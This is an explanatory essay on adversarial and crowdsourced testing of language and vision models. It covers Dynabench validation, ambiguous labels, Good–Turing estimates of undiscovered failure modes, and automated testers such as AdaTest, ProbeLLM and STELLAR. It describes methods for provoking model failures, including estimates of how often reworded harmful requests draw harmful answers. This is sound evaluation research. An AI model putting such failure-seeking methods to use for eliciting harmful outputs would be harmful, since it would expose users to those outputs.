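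Checking can also miss real failures. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions for Dynabench, as they describe in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. The platform counted 47 as having fooled the model. They judged that two of these had not fooled it and that ten others had, although the platform marked the model's answers to those ten as correct. This brought the total to 55. Dynabench accepted any answer that shared enough words with the writer's. In one case, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" when the right answer was a sequel to that film.

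Including the correctness of test items in the score can discourage invalid ones. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* does this for programs that generate claims to fool fact-checking models. One program fooled the models about as often as another, but its claims were so often incorrect that it scored worse than a random selection of unmodified claims.

### Inputs on which people reasonably disagree

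Extra validators don't solve the problem when an input has no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but some pedants and officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Asking more people would only show how many hold each view, because the disagreement doesn't come from carelessness. Bowman and Dahl cite earlier research that found significant ambiguity in about 20% of examples across several inference datasets.

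A search for errors tends to collect inputs that people label differently. Suppose people are evenly split on how to label 5% of inputs, and a model gets 2% of the others wrong. The model will disagree with the official label on about half of the ambiguous inputs, so these will make up about 57% of its apparent errors. That share will rise further if the model improves on the clear inputs.

Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AFLite. On the two inference tests that had labels from individual annotators, filtering with stronger models left examples that people agreed on less. Some of these examples may have been difficult or mislabelled rather than ambiguous.

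Bowman adds that the usual writing page can bias the labeling of borderline cases against the target model. If the model labels a slightly negative sentence neutral, a writer who earns a bonus for model failures has an incentive to label it negative.

Developers can leave out inputs on which validators disagree, or compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers, as Phang and colleagues suggest. If three out of five people call a sentence negative and two call it neutral, a 60% probability for "negative" matches their answers well, while a 99% probability doesn't reflect their disagreement, even though "negative" is the majority label.

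### What a set of errors leaves out

Bowman and Dahl also object that adversarial collection leaves out of the test whatever the target model already does well. If the model handles dates perfectly, the test will contain no errors about dates, and a later model could be very bad with dates without losing any points.

Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing in ordinary data, preferably from natural sources, to capture average as well as difficult cases. This deals with the missing dates, provided that developers report the two scores separately. A combined score depends on the proportion of provoked inputs. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 ordinary inputs right and 20% of 1,000 provoked ones. Its combined score is 55%, but with only 250 provoked inputs and the same accuracy on each kind, it would be 76%.

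Another worry is that writers will concentrate on the newest model's weaknesses while models lose skills that earlier versions had. To guard against this, Kiela and colleagues would test each model on every earlier round as well as on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. The old rounds then have the usual advantages of a fixed test set, but each still contains only an older model's errors, so it doesn't show how common those errors are.

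Their most basic reply is that they care more about the worst case than the average, because the worst case is what matters when people rely on a system for something critical. This is a good answer if a single failure would be unacceptable, since one validated error then shows that the system isn't ready, however rare the error is. But the worst error a crowd has found may not be the worst one that exists. And if a system can tolerate some errors, developers still need to know which are common enough to fix first.

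### Comparing models by how hard they are to fool

Provoked errors can support a fair comparison of models if testers also record the attempts that don't produce an error. Bowman and Dahl suggest adversarial competitions, which compare how hard it is to collect valid errors from each system. Dynabench's validated model error rate also counts every attempt, so a model doesn't automatically score zero when people try to fool it.

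Suppose organisers randomly assign writers to model A or model B, with the same instructions, pay and time. Each group makes 1,000 attempts, and validators confirm 120 errors for A and 60 for B. The error rates differ by six percentage points, give or take about 2.5 if the attempts are independent. Attempts by the same writer usually aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the organisers should also compare results writer by writer.

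Such a result would be good evidence that A is easier for these writers to fool, but it wouldn't show that A makes twice as many mistakes in ordinary use. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that many of their own successful questions were unnatural, and suggested that platforms score questions for naturalness.

### From a found error to a frequency

D2's objection to Challenge.AI was that a list of errors has no denominator. Bowman prefers an alternative to adversarial test sets that has one. He would use provoked errors to decide which features of language to study, then have careful workers collect and thoroughly validate a representative sample of those features. This is slower, but he thinks a smaller test set is often good enough.

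Suppose a customer-service classifier seems to struggle with sarcasm. Its developers first check this on new sarcastic sentences, and the model gets 60% wrong. They then take 2,000 random messages from real customers and find that 40 are sarcastic, of which the model gets 18 wrong. Sarcasm therefore causes errors on 0.9% of messages, give or take about 0.4 points. The model fails on 45% of the customers' sarcastic messages. That is lower than the 60% in the first test, perhaps because sarcasm written for a test is different or because 40 messages is a small sample.

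This becomes impractical for very rare failures, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes another way to estimate how often they occur in language models. A language model may fail on only some attempts at the same input. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal, so a developer can't assume that the risk for one wording applies to another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that when another model reworded harmful requests, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

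*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 requests was to make a model produce a particular behaviour. It then extrapolated from the riskiest of these to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk 72% of the time. Both sets of requests came from the same generated pool, so forecasts for real users could be less accurate.

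### How many kinds of failure remain undiscovered?

A random sample can also give an idea of what the developers haven't found. Alan Turing developed the basic method for estimating this while working on the Enigma codes during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applies it to software testing, where the "species" are types of program behaviour and each test input is an observation.

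The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can leave out one observation and check whether its type appears among the rest. It is missing only if that type was seen once. Doing this for each observation in turn gives f₁ cases out of n in which the one left out would have been new.

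Suppose the classifier gets 60 of the 2,000 customer messages wrong, and the developers sort these errors into 12 failure modes, five of which have only one example. The chance that the next message reveals a new failure mode is about 5/2,000, or 0.25%, and the chance that the next error does is about 5/60, or 8%.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a related formula for the total number of types:

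total types ≈ k · n / (n − f₁)

With k = 12 known modes and n = 60 errors, the formula gives a total of about 13 modes, so perhaps one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, because the formula works best when all modes are equally common, and undiscovered modes tend to be rare.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, even when testing has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test input will expose one, since an error would itself be a new type of behaviour.

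All these figures are rough. Another sample could easily have had two or nine modes with a single example instead of five, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimate has extremely high variance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of types. With 2,000 observations, the estimate is guaranteed only to be within about 11 percentage points of the truth, at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing accuracy to within one percentage point would take more than 250,000 observations, though the estimate is usually much closer to the truth than the guarantee requires. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a method for very small samples and tries it on 15 answers that a language model gave to the same question.

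The result also depends on how finely the developers sort the errors. If they split "sarcasm" into sarcasm about prices, staff and deliveries, they may create more modes with a single example and raise the estimate.

The guarantee assumes independent observations from a single source, and a crowd looking for errors doesn't fit that assumption well. Suppose workers discover three successful tricks and use each one 20 times. No failure mode appears only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero, even though the workers may have stopped looking for new ones. Developers should therefore calculate the estimate from a random sample of ordinary use, not from the crowd's errors.

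## Can language models take over the crowd's work?

Language models can now write most of the test inputs that crowds used to write. They can also check answers well when they have a definite right answer for comparison. They are less reliable at judging whether a reply is good enough, and they still depend on people to decide what to test. The first tools of this kind used the model only for suggestions and left the decisions to a person.

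### AdaTest

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, start from the observation that people are slow to think of new test sentences but quick to tell whether one is valid. A language model can write hundreds of sentences, but many of them will be useless. Their tool, AdaTest, combines the two:

1. The person chooses a topic, such as negation, that already has a few tests. Each test is a sentence with a statement about the right label.
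2. The language model GPT-3 sees about seven of these tests and writes between 25 and 150 similar ones.
3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the target model and puts the clearest failures at the top.
4. The person reads the top few and keeps the valid ones, which GPT-3 then sees in the next round.

The starting tests don't have to be failures, because each round builds on the tests that came closest to failing. One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave a 0% chance of being positive. Later suggestions about disappointing pizza and Thai escargot scored 28% and then 60%, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 94%.

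Ten people with a background in machine learning tried AdaTest and CheckList, the template tool from Ribeiro and colleagues, on a commercial sentiment classifier from Microsoft and on GPT-2, an early language model. They had eight minutes per task and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave CheckList a web page like AdaTest's, with instant results, and randomised the order of the tools, so neither a better interface nor practice explains the gain. AdaTest did better partly because tiny changes in wording can matter. The classifier got "I really liked this place" right but labelled "I really like this place" neutral, and few people filling in a template would think to try both tenses.

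In a second study, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content moderation model labelled toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an improved version of the Dynabench page. Everyone used the Dynabench-style page first, so they had five minutes of practice before using AdaTest, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

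Both studies counted individual failures rather than kinds of failure. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates and say that the experts tried a wider variety of things with AdaTest. Even so, a search that builds on the failures it has already found will tend to find many of the same kind.

### When the failures seem to run out

AdaTest's users can retrain the target model on the failures they find and then test it again. The second test matters because retraining can overcorrect. After Ribeiro and Lundberg taught a classifier that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, it often labelled strongly worded sentences on the subject, such as "I oppose the muslim ban", as neutral too.

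They also repaired a model that judges whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, and continued until failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested this repaired model with another tool, CoDev, which also uses GPT-3. CoDev quickly found about five further kinds of bug within each concept that the earlier work had "fixed". So when a search stops finding failures, there may still be others outside the area it covered.

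A later version, AdaTest++, gives people more control over where the search goes. For *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), researchers asked experts to think aloud about how they would test a model, then turned their strategies into reusable prompts. Industry practitioners tried the resulting tool. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), it makes good use of people's ability to organise what they find and test hypotheses about it.

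### AdaVision

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to pictures in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*. A user of their tool, AdaVision, types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool finds matching pictures among five billion from the web. The user marks some of the target model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then searches for more pictures like the ones the model got wrong, while GPT-3 generates other descriptions to try.

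Forty people tested image models in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with AdaVision and one with a simpler version that searched only by description. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of the 40 found at least two kinds of failure with AdaVision, compared with only one person using the simpler version. The failures included Google's object detector missing stop signs and bicycles that were partly covered in snow, and another model detecting microwaves on kitchen worktops that had none.

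Gao and colleagues then retrained an image classifier on the failures. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2% on new pictures of the same kinds and did not fall on the usual test set.

### Suggestions for paid workers

The participants in these studies were mostly experts or people who volunteered for a short session. *Models in the Loop* tested a language model's suggestions on 1,931 Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and earned a bonus for each one that fooled a question-answering model. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of 20 versions of the task. In most versions, workers could ask for a suggested question and then accept, edit or reject it. Some versions also suggested which words in the passage to use as the answer.

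These four versions show the main effects:

| Help for the worker | Median time per question | Validated error rate | Time per validated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Questions the target model seems to get wrong | 63.9 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| The same, with suggested answers | 44.2 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |
| The likeliest-sounding questions, with suggested answers | 38.5 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |

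The error rate more than tripled when the program suggested questions that the target model already seemed to get wrong, but workers saved no time per question. Suggesting the answers as well did save time. With both kinds of help, a worker is close to being a validator, since the program has done most of the writing and has already tried the question on the target model.

The version in the third row fooled the model most often, but a model trained on its questions did worse on the hardest tests than one trained on questions from the last row. This fits the earlier finding by Kaushik and colleagues that training only on successful attempts to fool a model can be worse than training on all the attempts.

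### ProbeLLM

ProbeLLM leaves the person out of the search. Huang and colleagues start it with questions from five existing benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, programming and common misconceptions. It then works as follows:

1. The program chooses between a broad search and a local one. In the broad search, a language model sees typical questions from the topics covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In the local search, it keeps the topic of an earlier question and changes details, such as a name or a quantity.
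2. The same language model works out the correct answer with the help of web searches and short Python programs. If a program fails, the model can retry up to three times before ProbeLLM discards the question.
3. The target model answers the question, and a judge model compares its answer with the reference answer.
4. The program updates its record of which searches have led to failures, then chooses again.

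ProbeLLM chooses between the two searches using nearly the same score as the bandit search described earlier. Each search's score is its share of failures so far, plus a bonus if it has had few questions. The broad search can therefore get the next question even if the local search has found failures more often. ProbeLLM uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

When the search ends, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into failure modes. A language model first describes how each answer was wrong, because grouping the questions by their wording would mostly group them by topic. Another program turns each question and its description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. A clustering program then forms groups where many failures have similar lists and leaves the rest ungrouped.

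Finally, a language model describes what the failures in each group have in common. Its prompt contains a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. In Jane's case, a sarcastic complaint about tea that the target model got wrong might appear next to a sincere one that it got right. Without the sincere complaint, the language model might wrongly describe the target as failing on complaints in general.

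### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues ran 100 rounds of the search from each benchmark, or 500 per target model. They also clustered the target models' errors on the existing benchmarks for comparison:

| Target model | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |

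For DeepSeek, about 121 grouped failures came from the benchmarks and 108 from ProbeLLM, so ProbeLLM didn't get more groups simply by finding more errors. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them again, only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both.

Ten groups may not mean ten separate causes, because the number of groups depends partly on the clustering program's settings. Pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were together in an average of 55% to 82% of all settings, depending on the target model. Huang and colleagues call this stable, but 55% seems rather low for deciding what to repair. In the five target models for which they report the figure, 32% to 51% of failures belonged to no group.

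The error rates on ProbeLLM's questions ranged from 31% to 90%, depending on the target model and the starting benchmark. They measure how well the search found difficult questions, not how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Many of the twelve models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

The error rates can be useful for comparing models if the writer, judge and starting questions stay the same. In one such comparison, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) to 29% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The number of failure groups fell from 16 to five, though some drop is expected when there are fewer failures to group. One of the GPT-5.2 groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Ordinary crowd workers could neither write such questions nor check the answers. If failures keep moving into specialist subjects,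 a general crowd will become less useful for finding them.

Each test case cost less than $0.10. At DeepSeek's average error rate of 42%, that is at most about 23 cents per apparent failure, compared with roughly $10.50 per validated error in Adversarial NLI. The tasks were very different, and the 23 cents excludes human checking, but even with a good deal of checking the cost would still be lower.

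### How many of the failures are real?

Huang and colleagues asked people to check a sample of the questions. About 94% were answerable, 96% were unambiguous and 94% had correct reference answers. Although few reference answers were wrong, selecting questions that a model appears to fail raises the proportion of wrong ones, as filtering did in Humanity's Last Exam. If 6.4% of all the questions had wrong reference answers and DeepSeek answered those questions correctly, they would make up about 15% of its apparent failures. Under the same assumptions, the proportion would be about 22% for GPT-5.2, which had a lower error rate.

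GPT-5.2 got 46% of the questions wrong when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, compared with 32% when the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Llama may have found more of GPT-5.2's weaknesses, but as the weaker model it may also have made more mistakes in its reference answers.

In the human check, the judge model agreed with people every time about whether an answer matched the reference, so it was not the problem. That task is fairly easy because the judge doesn't have to know the answer, but many real products have no reference answers.

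### STELLAR

In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that help drivers find places to go, including one from BMW. Their program, also called STELLAR, describes each request as a list of features. These cover content, such as the type of place, the cuisine and the minimum rating; style, such as politeness or slang; and small disturbances, such as a missing word or an "um". A language model then turns the list into a request, so "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite" becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

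Testing all 11,664,000 possible combinations of features would take nearly two years at five seconds each, so STELLAR uses a method modelled on evolution. It begins with 20 random combinations, runs the requests and scores each reply. Requests that got poor replies are more likely to become "parents" of the next generation. Two parents can swap features, so that an Italian restaurant and a German bar produce a German restaurant and an Italian bar. A feature can also change at random, which might turn the restaurant into a bakery. The cycle repeats for two or three hours.

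Across the systems tested, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other automatic methods, such as choosing the features at random.

Like AdaTest's search, breeding from failures produces many similar failures. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues tried to correct this with a new version, STELLAR-D, described in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). It keeps an archive of earlier failures and rewards requests that differ from them. It also regularly replaces some requests that don't cause failures with new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, generates several candidates for each replacement and picks the one least like anything in the archive.

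The researchers grouped the failures from all the methods into types and measured what share of the types each method covered. These are average results for a two-hour search on three of the systems:

| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: STELLAR-DS | Failures: random | Types: STELLAR | Types: STELLAR-DS | Types: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
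| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

Seeking variety turned up more types of failure but fewer failures overall. On the two open-source systems, random choice covered about as many types as STELLAR-DS but found far fewer failures. On a BMW prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, random choice did about as well as STELLAR-DS on both measures.

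The percentages are based on equal numbers of failures. If one method found 50 failures and another found 136, the researchers drew 50 at random from the 136 before counting types. This fairly measures how varied a method's failures are, but it leaves out any extra types among the other 86. The original STELLAR may therefore have covered as many types as STELLAR-DS by the end of its two hours. The more varied set is still better for a developer who can read only 50 failures.

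### When the judge is wrong

STELLAR compares the places an assistant recommends with the request, which needs little judgment. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, rates the wording of the reply for relevance, directness and whether it offers a next step. These ratings have weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 respectively, and a total below 0.75 counts as a failure. If each rating runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly relevant reply that offers a next step but is wordy enough to get 0 for directness scores 0.70 and fails. Some of the failures STELLAR reports may therefore be correct answers that were too long.

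Sorokin and colleagues checked the judge against ten people from BMW, who rated 30 exchanges about navigation. The judge's F1 score, the measure that Cabrera and colleagues used for their glasses classifier, was 0.71. If its two kinds of mistake were about equally common, most of the people would have accepted roughly 29 of every 100 replies it marked as failures. GPT-4o scored 0.73 and GPT-5 scored 0.70, so a stronger judge wouldn't have helped much. The people agreed only moderately about directness, which limits how well any judge can match them. On car controls, GPT-4o mini scored 0.96.

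An automatic search can also make a judge's mistakes more common. Suppose the judge is too harsh on replies that list several restaurants. STELLAR will count the requests that led to those replies as successes and generate more like them. After a few generations, a large share of the reported failures could come from the judge's harshness toward these lists.

A judge model may also accept a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than rejecting a correct one because nobody looks at the accepted answer again. This can happen when the judge and the target have learned the same falsehood, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. In the navigation tests, GPT-4o mini wrote the requests and judged the replies, and one of the assistants ran on GPT-4o, from the same company. A crowd of people can also share a false belief, but it is less likely to match one of the target model's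 errors.

People can estimate how many failures a judge misses by checking a random sample of the answers it passed. Checking only the failures it reported would reveal none of the missed ones. Suppose the judge passes 900 of 1,000 answers, and a person checks 100 of those 900 at random and finds four that are wrong. This suggests that the judge missed about 36 failures, though the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 90.

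### Imitating a varied crowd

Crowds are useful partly because people test in different ways. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this variety with PersonaTester, which uses language models to test ordinary phone apps rather than AI systems.

They began with 1,500 records of how real crowd workers had explored apps and classified each one by three traits: whether the worker went through the app step by step or jumped around, what the worker concentrated on (clicking, typing or the app's main functions), and what the worker typed (short, long or invalid text). These traits allow 18 combinations, and the nine most common covered 95.4% of the records. Each of the nine became a persona, a description of a type of tester for the language model to follow.

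One methodical persona switched off an alarm, changed the days it rings and saved it. After that, the alarm could no longer be switched on or deleted. Another persona typed invalid characters into the clock, and a third strayed into the vibration settings.

Each persona found between 29 and 38 crashes, while the same program without a persona found 22. The nine personas together also found more crashes than nine runs without a persona. The average persona found 3.4 bugs that made an app behave wrongly without crashing, hardly more than the three found without a persona. But together the nine personas found 11 different bugs of this kind, including those three. The benefit came mainly from combining personas that tested in different ways.

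These results don't show that PersonaTester can match a human crowd. Yu and colleagues recruited five students to try the tasks, but only to decide how much time to give the program. The nine personas also leave out the 4.6% of records in which workers behaved in less common ways. Those workers may be particularly valuable, because using an app in an unusual way is more likely to reveal a fault that nobody has found yet.

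### Sharing the assessment of reports

A large crowd produces more reports than developers can comfortably read, and many of the reports are poor. A team at Nanjing University built AI agents that grade reports on ordinary apps, and found that the grades closely matched the average ratings of six testing experts. In *More than a Judge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the agents' comments could help the people who write the reports.

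Twenty testers took part, in two groups. One group revised its reports about a first app after receiving comments on them. Its average score for clear writing rose from 82.8 to 91.5 out of 100, and its tests covered 96% of the app's required functions, up from 75%. The other group received comments only after testing a second app and improved similarly.

However, the agents that gave the advice also graded the revisions. If an agent tells testers to add a list of preconditions and then gives points for having one, the score will rise whether or not developers find the list useful. The experts' agreement with the agents was measured on earlier reports, which nobody had rewritten to follow the agents' advice.

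The first group's work on the second app, before it received any comments on that app, is a better test of learning. That work scored 87.5 for writing, compared with 79.0 for the second group, which had not yet received any comments. But one tester in the second group scored only 41. Without that person, the group's average is 83.2 and the gap shrinks from 8.5 points to 4.3. Wang and colleagues leave out a similarly weak tester from the first group when they compare coverage, which puts that group slightly ahead, but they keep the second group's weak tester when they compare writing.

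The study also measured the quality of reports, not the number of real bugs. A crowd could learn to write excellent reports and still find only the same faults as before.

### What people still add

The experiments on ProbeLLM, STELLAR and PersonaTester compared programs with other programs, so they can't show what people would have found on the same systems. Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison between the groups of failures that AdaVision's users found and those from Domino, a program that automatically groups a model's errors. The users' groups had failure rates two to three times as high. Gao and colleagues explain that automatic groups can be hard to understand, or can be based on a few chance errors, in which case the model does well on new pictures that fit the description.

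Some of this advantage may come from the larger collection of pictures AdaVision can search. AdaVision's users also had a lot of automated help, so the result supports combining people with programs rather than relying on people alone. A failure rate also doesn't show which kinds of failure only one side found.

People also know things about their own lives that others find hard to imitate. In the AdaTest study of political statements, progressives and conservatives each wrote tests for their own side, then wrote tests while posing as someone from the other. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked six more people whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their side. The six said yes about twice as often when the writer held those views. If people this familiar with each other's politics struggle to imitate each other, a language model playing a persona may struggle too, and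 a developer outside the group may not notice.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. Whether a navigation assistant should be marked down for a long answer depends on what drivers want, and the BMW raters didn't fully agree on this. Sorokin and colleagues used those ratings to derive the weights in STELLAR's score, and experts at the company confirmed the weights. A language model can apply such a standard thousands of times, but letting it also choose the standard would make its evaluation of a product circular.

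People can also use a product in ways that its testers did not expect. STELLAR can only combine the features on its list, which the researchers drew up from real requests, a database of places and conversations with BMW's experts. BMW's assistant can also answer questions about the state of the car and look things up in the manual, but the content features on the list describe only places to go. Even a long search is therefore unlikely to test how the assistant responds when a driver asks about a warning light.
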